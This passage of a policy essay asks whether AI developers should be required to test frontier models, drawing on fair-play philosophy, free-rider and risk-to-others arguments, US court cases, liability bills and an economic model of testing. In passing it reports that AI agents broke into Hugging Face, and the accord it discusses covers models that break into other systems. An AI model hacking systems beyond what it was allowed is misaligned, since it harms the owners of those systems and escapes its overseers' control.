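Hart required only that the fifth developer had benefited. Rawls also required that it had accepted the benefit, and he kept that requirement in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). By then he had stopped using fair play to explain why citizens should obey the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* attributes this change to the fact that people cannot avoid the state's benefits and that the state claims a right to make them pay.

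AI testing may not be a cooperative scheme. Simmons holds that no such scheme exists where people have no common plan and are unaware of cooperating. If four developers test only because each fears lawsuits, they are not sacrificing anything for one another, and a fifth that benefits from their caution is merely lucky. Shared commitments such as the White House Accord come closer to what Hart and Rawls had in mind.

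The principle of fair play also does not apply if nobody tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes cases in which some people produce a good while others ride free from cases in which nobody produces it. When nobody produces the good, no one relies on anyone else's sacrifice, so it is hard to see who has treated whom unfairly. Yet the collective-action argument for a mandate is strongest when nobody in the industry tests. Fair play can explain why a straggler should contribute to an existing testing scheme, but not why the industry should start one.

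Hart also held that the duty is owed to the other participants. The four companies that test are therefore the ones with a complaint against the fifth, and presumably they could waive it. Members of the public would suffer most from a dangerous model, but under this principle they have no claim against the fifth company unless they have also carried some of the burden.

Rawls limited the principle to benefits that need the cooperation of everyone, or nearly everyone. That condition would exempt the fifth company too easily. Simmons imagines a neighbourhood that bans evening lawn-watering to keep up the water pressure, although half the residents could water their lawns without lowering it. A resident who waters anyway still takes advantage of the neighbours who obey the ban. Likewise, a developer can't excuse itself by saying that four careful companies are enough.

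### Nozick's loudspeakers

Robert Nozick attacked the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, your 364 adult neighbours find a public-address system and start broadcasting daily entertainment, with a different person assigned each day to play records, read the news and tell stories. You have sometimes opened your window to listen and enjoyed it. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you needn't take it, because you may prefer no broadcasts to a year of them that requires a day's work from you.

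Nozick accepts the obvious repair, that people owe nothing unless they gain more from what others do than they give up by doing their share, but he does not think it is enough. You might gain only slightly from the broadcasts while your neighbours love them, and it would be odd if you then owed as much work as they did. He also argues that people who haven't consented owe nothing, however much they benefit. Nobody may throw books into people's houses and then send a bill, and a group has no more right to do this than one person has.

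The fifth company can make the same argument. It never asked its rivals to test, it misled nobody, and it would have acted the same way whatever they did. If it is the same size as the others, their testing is worth more to it than its own tests would cost, so it can't object to the amount. It has to argue instead that nobody should be billed for a benefit they didn't request.

### Accepting a benefit that nobody can avoid

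Simmons answers that fair play was never meant to bind bystanders. If a mad doctor kidnaps you and injects you with a drug that makes you stronger and cleverer, you have benefited, but you have not accepted the benefit. To accept a benefit, a person must either try to get it and succeed, or take it willingly and knowingly. His example is Jones, who votes against a neighbourhood well, refuses to help pay for it, and then draws water from it every night. Jones owes a share even though he never consented, so duties of fair play do not depend on consent.

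Jones could easily have left the water alone. Simmons calls such benefits "readily available" and contrasts them with "open" ones, which people can avoid only at great inconvenience. Extra police protection on request is readily available, while the general safety that comes from police patrols is open. AI testing produces both kinds of benefit. A developer that obtains its rivals' library of attacks and uses it without contributing is in Jones's position. The lower chance of a catastrophe that closes the industry is an open benefit, which a developer could avoid only by leaving the business.

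On this account, a company can accept an open benefit only under strict conditions. It must know that the benefit comes from a cooperative scheme, must not regard the benefit as forced on it, and must think the benefit worth the burden, so that it would choose both together over neither. A developer of ordinary size should make that choice, since it gains more than it loses when everyone tests. Its conduct might also show acceptance. If it tells legislators that no testing law is necessary because the industry already tests its models, while it tests none of its own, it has used the others' work about as deliberately as Jones used the well. A developer that releases its model and says nothing has probably received the benefit without accepting it.

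In another of Simmons's examples, two tenants refuse to help tidy their neighbourhood. Oscar likes weeds and hates what his neighbours are doing. Willie enjoys the result, but he would rather live somewhere ugly than spend his weekends on yard work. Simmons thinks Willie is not a free rider, although most people would call him one. His reason is that a salesman who works in the neighbourhood every day enjoys its tidiness just as much, and nobody would expect him to pull weeds.

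This makes the duty depend on what the recipient thinks the benefit is worth, so Samuelson's false signals are a problem for philosophers as well as economists. Outsiders can at least check a company's claim against its accounts, but Willie's neighbours have no similar way to check his.

### Replies to the firm that never asked

Richard Arneson proposed in 1982 that people can owe a contribution toward a benefit they did not choose. His principle (quoted in full in Cullity 1995, *Moral Free Riding*) applies to non-excludable benefits. If four developers lower the risk of catastrophe, for example, they can't withhold that benefit from a fifth. The benefit must be worth the burden to each recipient, and the scheme must divide its burdens fairly. People must also either have accepted the benefit or have had no possibility of accepting it voluntarily. When these conditions are met, those who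 contribute have a right that the other beneficiaries contribute their share.

The company's defence that it never asked for the benefit is then weak, because nobody could have offered it a choice. It may do better to appeal to another of Arneson's conditions, which is that private rewards could not feasibly attract enough voluntary contributions. If cheaper insurance, a respected auditor's approval or access to the library of attacks would persuade most developers to contribute, his principle gives the contributors no claim on the fifth company.

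Arneson (2011) argues in a handout that someone who takes your car without permission acts wrongly whether or not he means you harm, and that the same is true of someone who consumes a public good without contributing a fair share. Ignorance affects how much blame he deserves, but his act is still impermissible. A start-up that did not know its rivals' testing protected it could therefore owe a share without being to blame for not having contributed.

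Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, thinks Nozick's examples persuade because the goods in them are trivial. He replaces the loudspeakers with defence against neighbours who have promised a massacre, or with limits on driving when smog is making people ill. A resident who refuses to help then looks like a free rider, even if the scheme grew up around him. Every member of the community needs these goods for an acceptable life, and Klosko argues that their importance overrides a person's usual right to decide whether to join. The benefits must clearly exceed the burdens, the scheme must distribute both fairly, and its members must prove that it meets these conditions. In *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*, he adds that refusing a public good doesn't have the same implications as refusing a good that others can withhold, since the person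 who refuses receives the public good anyway.

Protection from an AI-assisted epidemic is plainly an indispensable good, but protection from a backlash against the AI industry is not, since a company could lose its business without making anyone's life unacceptable. The principle therefore covers only part of what the fifth company receives. The principle also seems to apply to too many people. A baker is safer because four developers test their models, and his safety is as indispensable to him as it is to anyone at the fifth company. If receiving an indispensable good creates a duty to contribute, the baker has that duty too, and the obvious way to collect his share is to fund testing through taxes.

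The answer might be that testing is a restraint, like limiting pollution, and that everyone's part is to refrain from releasing untested models. The baker does his part without effort. This explains why the burden falls on developers, but it assumes that people ought not to release untested models. The best reason for that is the danger to others, which doesn't depend on the benefit the company receives.

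Klosko also accepts that hopeless schemes create no duties. His examples are ancient Melos, facing an Athenian force it could not beat, and the Alamo in 1836, where the commander let anyone leave. If AI misuse is a weakest-link problem, one careless developer abroad could make the others' testing hopeless, and then nobody would have a duty to contribute to it.

Klosko allows a scheme that supplies something indispensable to add goods that are merely desirable. An objector must then show that the whole package is unfair or no longer worth its burdens. A law on catastrophic risk could therefore also require tests of everyday reliability. Klosko's reason is that people can seldom separate one burden from the rest. A developer often can, since it knows roughly what each test costs, so the presumption in favor of the whole package should be weaker in its case.

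Cullity starts with a bus passenger who doesn't buy a ticket. She may harm no one, but she relies on other people's willingness to pay and exempts herself. Cullity concludes that the unfairness lies in refusing to contribute to something that exists only because others contribute, not in taking the ride deliberately, since paying passengers do that too. A passenger who boards meaning to pay, finds no conductor and keeps her money is as unfair as one who never meant to pay. On his view, a person can therefore be unfair in refusing to contribute to a benefit he never sought. His example is a fisherman on a polluted lake. The other fishermen agree to stop polluting and to clean it up, but he refuses, saying that he did not ask for their help and that they can find another lake.

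Some bills for unrequested services are still unreasonable. Cullity imagines elves who repair any shoes left outside overnight and charge a fair price. If such bills were binding, people would have to pay for every unsolicited service worth its price, and nearly everyone would be worse off. But nearly everyone would gain if demands like the fishermen's were binding. He therefore considers it unfair to refuse when participating in the scheme brings the person a net benefit, when treating all comparable demands as binding would not make practically everyone worse off, and when the refusal is not itself a legitimate moral protest.

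The company that never asked for its rivals' testing is much like the fisherman. A company that paid for advertisements praising AI in general and then invoiced its competitors would be more like the elves. A developer may fairly refuse the tests in protest if the leading companies have written them to suit their own models, but this defect doesn't excuse a developer that would have skipped testing anyway.

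Of the three replies to "we never asked", Cullity's is the strongest because it starts from a judgement about bus fares that most people share. His argument is still incomplete, because taking the ride and not paying might be unfair only in combination, even if taking the ride is innocent by itself. He sees this possibility and answers that nobody has explained how the combination would produce the unfairness. That challenges his opponents to provide an explanation but doesn't refute them.

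### The small firm that pays more than it gains

The small firm in the earlier example gains $1 million, not $4 million, from each firm's testing, so under a mandate it receives $5 million in benefits and pays $10 million.

| Arrangement ($ million) | Each of the four larger firms | Small firm | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tests | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The four test and the small firm is exempt | 6 | 4 | 28 |
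| All five test and each pays for its own tests | 10 | −5 | 35 |
| All five test and pay in proportion to their benefits | 8.2 | 2.1 | 35 |

If the small firm must pay the full cost of testing, it is a forced rider and the fairness argument fails. The case doesn't meet even Nozick's minimum condition, because the firm gains 4 from the others' testing and its own would cost 10. On Simmons's account, the firm is in Willie's position and has accepted nothing. Arneson's requirement that the benefit be worth its cost to each recipient isn't met either. In a similar example from Cullity, a town bills a poor man for immaculate pavements when tolerable ones would have suited him. The work may be good value, but he would be better off with neither the pavements nor the bill, so he isn't favouring himself by refusing to pay.

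Klosko's view is harder to classify, because he compares benefits and burdens for the community as a whole. A soldier may have a duty to go on a mission that will probably kill him, provided that his commanders chose him fairly. The five firms together gain 35, so perhaps the small firm should accept its loss. But a fair choice could have sent another soldier, whereas the small firm loses every time this scheme runs. Klosko adds in a note that a person is free of the obligation if nobody can show that the good benefits him enough.

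The result changes if the small firm is charged less. Simmons takes a fair share to be proportional to the benefits received, which also answers Nozick's worry about the neighbour who hardly cares for the broadcasts. In the example, five sets of tests cost 50 and produce benefits of 85, with 20 going to each of the four larger firms and 5 to the small one. Each larger firm's proportional share is about 11.8, and the small firm's is about 2.9. The small firm then gets more from the others' testing than it pays, so it can no longer say it would prefer no scheme.

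Fairness doesn't support exempting the small firm here, even though the firm would prefer an exemption, which would give it 4. The larger firms get 8.2 each if they help pay for its tests and only 6 if the law exempts it, and the small firm gains either way. In practice nobody could measure these benefits so exactly, so a law might use revenue as a rough substitute. A company with few sales can still have a dangerous model, but proportional shares handle this fairly well because they lower what the small firm pays without reducing what it has to test.

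### Union fees and advertising levies in American courts

The US Supreme Court heard a similar complaint from people who did not want to pay for others' speech. In *Abood v. Detroit Board of Education* (1977), it held that public schools could require teachers who stayed out of the union to pay a fee towards collective bargaining, as Education Week (2018) recounts. The Court based its decision on preserving workplace peace and preventing non-members from free-riding. But the union could not spend objectors' money on political causes unrelated to bargaining.

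The court overruled *Abood* by five votes to four in *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018). Justice Samuel Alito held that the fees made non-members subsidise private speech on matters of substantial public concern, according to the professors' association AAUP. The old justifications, workplace peace and preventing free riding, could not outweigh this. On workplace peace, JD Supra notes that unions already represented millions of public employees in the federal government and in the 28 states that prohibited such fees. The majority said that preventing free riding was not a compelling state interest and that free-rider arguments generally fail against First Amendment objections.

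Mark Janus, the Illinois state employee who objected, argued that he had been "shanghaied for an unwanted voyage" rather than riding free to a place he wanted to reach, which fits Nozick's view. Emory Law (2018), which quotes the line, also gives the opposing argument that the law obliges a union to bargain for non-members, so it can't withhold the benefit from them. In Simmons's neighbourhood example, Janus was claiming to be Oscar, who dislikes the result, rather than Willie, who only dislikes the price. A developer could hardly claim to dislike a lower risk of catastrophe. The ruling left unions some protection where the benefit goes to one person. According to the law firm Severson & Werson's summary, less intrusive means can stop non-members from profiting unduly when a union represents them in disciplinary proceedings.

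The cases on advertising levies resemble the bill from the elves, and their outcomes differed because the schemes around the levies did. In *Glickman v. Wileman Brothers & Elliott* (1997), the US Supreme Court upheld charges on California fruit growers for generic advertising of peaches, plums and nectarines. The growers already belonged to a marketing programme that restricted competition among them, and the majority treated the charges as part of that economic regulation. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), the court struck down a charge on mushrooms that paid mostly for advertising and was not part of a comparable programme. The company had objected because it wanted to tell customers that its own mushrooms were better. In *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), the court upheld a levy on cattle sales that paid for beef advertisements. The federal government controlled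 the message, which made the advertisements government speech, and the First Amendment gives nobody a general right to refuse to fund government speech.

All five are speech cases, so they don't settle whether a government may require safety tests. Requiring a company to test a model for dangerous capabilities doesn't make it pay for somebody else's opinion, and American courts usually judge ordinary safety and economic regulation by a much more lenient standard. Some duties that often accompany testing would be closer to these cases, since a developer might object to publishing conclusions it disputes or to paying dues to an industry body that also lobbies. *Johanns* suggests that a levy would be legally safer if a public agency controlled any message the levy funded.

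### A payment, a test or a reproach

Even a company that behaves unfairly may be entitled to be left alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a village that needs a fence against tigers. A villager who won't help collect wood is unreasonable, but perhaps the others should just build the fence and despise him. To justify forcing him to help, they would also have to show that the fence is important enough and that they can't expect to build it without penalties for shirking. Cullity adds that the fishermen may not enforce their own complaint. If everyone could enforce their own complaints, nearly everyone would be worse off than under a system that leaves force to the police. But he thinks a coercive scheme may use its prescribed penalties if it meets the same conditions as a voluntary one.

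The four testing companies may therefore criticise the fifth, and a legislature may go further if it has good evidence that criticism won't work. A company that sells to the same customers as its rivals has a poor defence if it objects, as a hermit might, that others have no business imposing their idea of reasonable cooperation on someone who wants nothing to do with them. It has a better defence if people disagree about whether the tests are worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that such disagreements call for a democratic decision, with limits on what a majority may take from a minority.

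It is less clear that the fifth company must test its own models rather than, say, put $10 million into a common fund. Hart spoke of a "similar submission" to the rules, which suggests that only testing would satisfy the duty. If fairness concerns the size of the burden, as it does for Simmons, the payment may be enough. A bus passenger owes the other passengers only the fare, but a fisherman who pays to clean up the lake and keeps polluting it has not done his part.

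Testing is more like the lake, since no other company's tests will find the faults in the fifth company's model. But if the fund bought each of the other four companies as much safety as the fifth company's tests would have, they would lose nothing by accepting money instead. Where developers really are cooperating and a company benefits, they have a good claim in fairness that it should share the cost. They can insist on testing rather than payment only if the money would buy them less protection.

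## The case from risk imposed on others

A payment into a common fund might satisfy the fifth company's rivals, but it would not protect a hospital that the company's untested model could harm. People outside the industry have a simpler complaint than the four testers, which is that the company exposes them to a danger they never accepted, although it could reduce that danger at a reasonable cost. On this view, the company has to test whether or not it benefits from its rivals' testing.

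The free-rider complaint is about a benefit the company receives, while this one is about a risk it imposes on others, so either can hold without the other. If only one company in the world built frontier models, it would have nobody to free-ride on, but its untested model would be just as dangerous. If five companies exist and none of them tests, there is no cooperative scheme and so no duty of fair play, but each company still endangers the public.

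Even Nozick, who thought nobody owed a day's work for the loudspeakers, accepted limits on endangering others. In the same book he allows a community to forbid an epileptic to drive, as long as it compensates him. He requires compensation only when the forbidden activity is common and important in people's lives, and releasing an untested frontier model hardly qualifies. A firm asked to contribute to a benefit can object that it never asked for it, but that objection does not justify putting others in danger.

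### How much danger one untested model adds

In the earlier example, a model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is 2 per cent untested and 0.5 per cent tested. The risks are independent, so the chance that no model causes one is the product of the five separate chances. If *k* of the five companies test, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.98^(5 − *k*) × 0.995^*k*.

| Companies that test | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
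|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% |
| 1 | 8.2% |
| 2 | 6.8% |
| 3 | 5.4% |
| 4 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 2.5% |

When four of the five companies test, the annual risk of a catastrophe falls by 5.7 percentage points, about four-fifths of the fall if all five tested. The free-rider complaint is that the fifth company gets this benefit without testing its own model. The complaint about danger is that its untested model keeps the risk about 1.5 points higher than it need be, for itself and everyone else. If nothing changed for ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 33 per cent with the fifth model untested and 22 per cent with all five tested.

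These figures are illustrative. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the risks are unlikely to be fully independent, because companies build similar models in similar ways.

The argument also needs a standard for how much risk is too much, since even a tested model has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and people impose small risks on one another whenever they drive. American negligence law offers one, proposed by Judge Learned Hand in 1947, under which a person is at fault for omitting a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. By that standard, a company should run $10 million of tests that lower the chance of a catastrophe by 1.5 points if the catastrophe would cost more than about $670 million. For a $10 billion catastrophe, the tests would prevent $150 million of expected harm. But if they detected so little that the risk fell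 only from 2 to 1.99 per cent, they would prevent about $1 million, and the danger to others would not justify requiring them.

### Four companies that divide the two arguments

Fairness and the danger to others are both reasons for a company of ordinary size with a dangerous model to contribute to the industry's safety. The two arguments lead to different conclusions about less typical companies.

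| Company | What fairness requires | What the danger to others requires |
|---|---|---|
| A small firm with a dangerous model | At most a small share of the cost | Full tests of its model |
| A large firm with a harmless model | A full share of the cost | Nothing, once it has shown that the model is harmless |
| A firm that tests equally well in private | Little more, unless it uses what the others share | Proof that it has tested |
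| A firm that would gladly forgo the benefit | Probably nothing | Full tests of its model |

In the earlier example, the small firm's fair share of the industry's testing was about $2.9 million because it gained so little. But the danger to the public does not fall with the firm's revenue. Requiring the firm to pay for $10 million of tests may make it a forced rider, but that is no objection here. A haulage company likewise can't refuse a brake inspection on the grounds that it costs more than the company gains from safer roads. Other companies or the state could subsidise the tests. If nobody does and the firm can't afford them, it can hold back the model.

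The large firm is in the opposite position. If its model carries no risk, testing by the other four lowers the total risk from 7.8 to 2 per cent, and the firm gains a great deal. Testing its own model would not reduce the risk further, so fairness could require the firm to contribute money but could hardly require it to test. But nobody knows a model is harmless until someone has examined it. A cheap first screen, like the automated stage in Anthropic's 2024 proposal, would largely address this problem without making the firm pay for expert testing.

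A firm that tests in private and fixes the problems it finds does its part for public safety, but outsiders have only its word for this. They can therefore ask it to let a regulator or auditor check, though they have less reason to demand that it publish everything. Its rivals may want more than this check. The firm has borne as heavy a burden as they have, which should satisfy Simmons, but if it uses their shared library of attacks, it also owes them its findings.

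The owners of the fourth firm would sincerely rather risk a backlash that closes the industry than pay for tests. They are not free riders on Simmons's account, because they have not accepted the benefit, or on Cullity's, because they gain nothing overall. They still have to test, because their freedom to be careless with their own investment does not extend to other people's lives.

If danger is the reason for mandatory testing, whether a company is covered should depend on what its models can do. A revenue threshold suits a levy better than a testing rule, because it can miss a small firm with a dangerous model.

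### The comparison with refusing a vaccine

Free riding and danger are also separate issues in arguments about vaccination. When enough people are immune to a contagious disease, outbreaks die out and even the unvaccinated are fairly safe (herd immunity). A healthy adult who refuses the vaccine takes advantage of people who accepted a sore arm and a small risk of side effects. He may also infect a baby who is too young to be vaccinated. Someone with a dangerous allergy to the vaccine isn't a free rider, because nobody could fairly ask him to take it, but he can infect the baby just as easily.

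The philosopher Jessica Flanigan defended compulsory vaccination in 2014 on the grounds that refusing a vaccine endangers other people. She compared it to firing a gun into the air in celebration. The bullet will probably hurt nobody, but the shooter has no right to impose that risk on bystanders. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), when it let the city of Cambridge fine a man $5 for refusing a smallpox vaccination. It held that liberty does not include acting without regard for the harm it may do to others. The court was much less receptive to free-rider arguments in *Janus*, though that case concerned speech.

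The comparison with vaccination fails in several ways, and some of the differences strengthen the case for testing AI. An unvaccinated person endangers others only if he catches the disease, so when nearly everyone else is vaccinated, he is best protected by their immunity and poses the least risk to others. An AI model can do harm even if every other model is safe. In the example, the fifth company's failure to test adds about as much risk when all the others test as when none of them do. The company can't argue, as someone who refuses a vaccine can, that other people's precautions have made its own unnecessary.

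One refuser among millions also makes almost no difference, whereas the fifth company accounts for about half the remaining risk. Another philosopher, Jason Brennan, replied to this problem in 2018 with the clean hands principle, that people must not take part in collectively imposing an unjustified risk, even if their own contribution is negligible. AI developers usually make enough of a difference that the principle isn't needed, but deliberate misuse can be an exception. Suppose two companies release equally capable models without safeguards, and a criminal needs only one. Each company can truthfully say that its own safeguards would have changed nothing, because the criminal would have used the other model. Brennan's principle rules out that excuse, which would otherwise leave neither company answerable for a serious danger they created together.

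A vaccine also enters a person's body, and many people who think refusal is wrong still oppose compulsion for that reason. That objection doesn't apply to a company, which can also keep a model off the market much more easily than a person can avoid other people. But a government that requires AI testing has much weaker evidence that it reduces the danger than a government that requires vaccination. Researchers have used large trials to measure how well vaccines work, and tests of AI models have no comparable record.

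### Paying for the damage afterwards

People who accept that a company is responsible for the dangers it creates may still oppose mandatory testing. The state could instead make each developer pay for any harm its model causes. This would leave the choice of precautions to the company, which usually knows its own model best, and wouldn't burden a developer whose model never hurts anyone.

On 1 October 2026 Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced a bill along these lines, the AI Agent Accountability Act, after OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that it knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Operators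 would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Hawley's slogan was "if you break it, you pay for it", but MeriTalk also quotes him saying that his target is companies that design their agents "in a reckless fashion". Under the bill, a careful developer whose agent still did damage might owe nothing.

Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill covers only hacking, and it had not passed when the law firm Dickinson Wright discussed it on 9 November in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Two other proposals are broader. Hawley's earlier AI LEAD Act, introduced with Senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims, according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce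 Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

A rule that depends on what the developer knew could discourage testing, because a test showing that a model is good at hacking gives prosecutors evidence, while a developer that never tested can plead ignorance. The words "had reason to know" limit that defence, especially once other companies have published worrying results for similar models. A duty to test would remove most of what remains of the defence.

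Victims may also struggle to establish who is responsible. Legal experts at an October 2026 panel, described in *Panel* (Keith, 2026), thought existing law was least clear when a user deliberately directs an agent to do wrong, when several parties have modified an open-source model, and when nobody intended the harm. Dickinson Wright adds that one large AI provider's terms now make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause can settle which of the two companies bears the loss, but a third party whose systems the agent has damaged never agreed to it.

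The most serious limit of liability is that a company can't pay more than it has. In the example, testing lowers the chance that a company's model causes a catastrophe by 1.5 points. If the catastrophe would cost $10 billion and the company could pay for it, testing would save the company $150 million in expected damages, so it would be willing to spend $10 million on tests. But a company with $200 million in assets can lose only $200 million, so testing saves it only $3 million and it does better to skip the tests. The same is true of any company worth less than about $670 million, however large the damage might be. Lawyers call such a defendant "judgment-proof". Liability therefore deters small firms with dangerous models the least, unless the law also requires them to carry insurance.

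Executives can face criminal penalties even when their company has no assets left, and Murphy has said that heads of AI companies should face prison for the damage their products do. But prosecutors generally have to prove that a defendant had a particular state of mind, and the panellists Keith describes warned against assuming that a developer had that state of mind just because its agent broke the law.

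### An economic model of testing and liability

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, studies how testing, approval and liability work together. It models a single developer with a finished algorithm and many identical households. In the first period, the developer either sells the algorithm to everyone or tries it out on a limited group. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the algorithm is, but it also exposes more people. In the second period, the developer sells to everyone or withdraws the algorithm. With only one developer, nobody can free-ride, and the case for regulation comes from harm to others.

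A simplified version with invented figures shows the main results. Suppose the algorithm is worth $100 to each user, and the developer charges that price. Each sale does $2 of expected harm to each of 100 households and none to the developer. The total expected harm is $200, so society loses $100 on every sale.

Mandatory testing will prevent those sales only if someone also makes the developer act on the results. Even if a trial proved the $200 figure, the developer would otherwise still release the algorithm, because it collects $100 and pays nothing.

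Liability can do that if the developer and society agree about the risk. A developer that expects to pay $200 in damages for every $100 sale will withdraw the algorithm, and Guerreiro and colleagues show that it will then also make the right decision about testing. But they think AI developers tend to be more optimistic than the rest of society. If this developer expects harm of only 50 cents per household, it expects to pay $50 per sale and keeps selling the algorithm, even though it will have to pay for all the damage.

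The government could instead charge the developer in advance, using its own estimate of the harm. That corrects the decision to release, but an optimistic developer still expects too much from a trial and runs it on too many people. In the model, the best size for a risky trial, from the point of view of whoever is choosing it, is

*κ* × (*αΛN*/*κ*)^(1/(1 − *α*)),

up to a maximum of *κ*, the smallest group certain to produce information. *N* is the number of households, and *α*, which lies between 0 and 1, describes how the chance of learning something depends on the size of the trial. *Λ* is the expected later gain from the information, per household, divided by the expected cost of exposing one more person now. If *α* is one-half, a developer whose *Λ* is twice society's will want a trial four times as large. A tax could correct this only if it rose with the developer's optimism, and then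 every developer would pretend to be a pessimist.

The policy they recommend doesn't require the government to know what the developer believes. When the risk is high enough, the regulator limits the size of the trial and then uses the results to approve or forbid general release. In the model, this achieves the best possible outcome for society even if the developer can't pay for all the harm.

An earlier version of the paper reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that testing followed by official approval was not enough, whereas mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome, even if the developer never had to pay more than its revenue. The results differ because the earlier version assumed that the developer also chose how novel to make its algorithm. Approval could stop a harmful release, but a developer that bore little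 of the harm would still choose to develop an algorithm that was too risky. Liability gave it a reason to choose a less risky one from the start.

The earlier version also assumed that everyone agreed about the risks and that a trial revealed the harm exactly. If the developer in the example knows that each sale will do $200 of harm, liability capped at $100 per sale still takes all its revenue, so it gains nothing by releasing. The combination works perfectly whenever a trial is worth running. When immediate release would have been better, the only loss is the delay, which is small if trials are short.

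Tests for catastrophic risk leave some uncertainty about harm. A tested model in the five-company example still has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of damage, an expected cost of $50 million a year. A company with $200 million in assets expects to pay only $1 million of that, so it would profit from releasing a model whose total benefit was $20 million. In the 2026 version, where some uncertainty remains after testing, capped liability fails both before and after the trial. Approval is therefore the better safeguard against rare catastrophes, while testing combined with liability suits frequent harms that a trial can measure. But the 2026 version leaves out the choice of how risky a model to build, so it doesn't refute the earlier finding that approval alone gives developers too little reason for caution when they make that choice. A law could sensibly use both approval and liability.

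Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs about risk, and they assume developers are never more pessimistic than the regulator. If the regulator exaggerates the danger, it will forbid AI models that would have done more good than harm, and by this standard those mistakes are successes. Guerreiro and colleagues themselves think liability works well when developers know much more than the regulator, the two largely agree about the risks, and courts can make developers pay.

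## The case for voluntary testing, and schemes in between

Opponents of a mandate argue that the leading companies have enough at stake to test without being ordered to. In the earlier example, a company that tests its model lowers the yearly chance of a ruinous accident by about 1.5 percentage points. If the accident would wipe out a company worth $100 billion, testing saves it about $1.5 billion in expected losses and costs it $10 million. A company in that position would test regardless of what its rivals did, so a mandate would be redundant.

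President Trump takes roughly this view, saying that AI companies "understand that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The argument is strong for cheap tests at rich companies. It is weaker when a bad result would mean delaying a model for months, because the lost sales could cost far more than the tests. Like liability, it is also weak for companies that have few assets or whose executives underestimate the danger. Thomas (2026) points out in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee because its competitors were "blazing ahead", although it still had as much to lose from a catastrophe.

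### Wrong tests, new entrants and unrequested benefits

A law may also lock in the wrong tests. Thomas, who wants binding rules, concedes that a framework written for OpenAI's GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4. A company required to run an outdated test has to spend skilled employees' time on it and may be tempted to treat a pass as proof of safety.

Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, raised a similar worry in September 2026, when Senator John Kennedy tried to pass a bill by unanimous consent. The bill would have required developers of advanced AI to install an emergency "kill switch". Paul objected, and Anews reports that he thought Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study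 the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as another delay.

Paul objected to compulsory equipment, not compulsory tests, and a testing law limited to frontier developers would not affect the doctors. But his point about acting before Congress understands the subject also applies to testing, because legislators who cannot yet say which tests predict real harm are badly placed to list the ones developers must run.

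Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), suspects that large AI companies want regulation because it will protect them. Giving his personal opinion in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he describes the rules they are asking for as "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Mandatory tests could hold back smaller companies because $10 million of testing would take half the revenue of a company that earns $20 million a year, but only 0.1 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion.

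Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of compliance hardly keeps anyone out. That is a good answer for a company that trains such a model from scratch, but not for a small one that modifies another company's model. Newcomers can also be at a disadvantage without a mandate. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy that the US government had not shared the details of its voluntary framework.

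The last objection, one of principle, is that a shared benefit is not enough to justify compulsion. Testing benefits companies that don't pay for it, but so do many other things that nobody would make compulsory. When one developer trains engineers who later move to its rivals, the rivals gain, and no law requires them to run training courses. Nozick makes the same point about neighbours with his loudspeaker example. Supporters of compulsion therefore have to show something more, such as a large net gain that less burdensome measures would not achieve. The objection does not affect the argument for compulsion based on danger to others.

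### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI.) Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the text, which asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

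1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

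The auditor checks only whether the company's controls work as the company intended, so a developer could pass by faithfully running a weak test. None of the four layers sets a common test, requires a company to publish its results, or defines when it must hold back a model. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write standards, which could fill some of these gaps.

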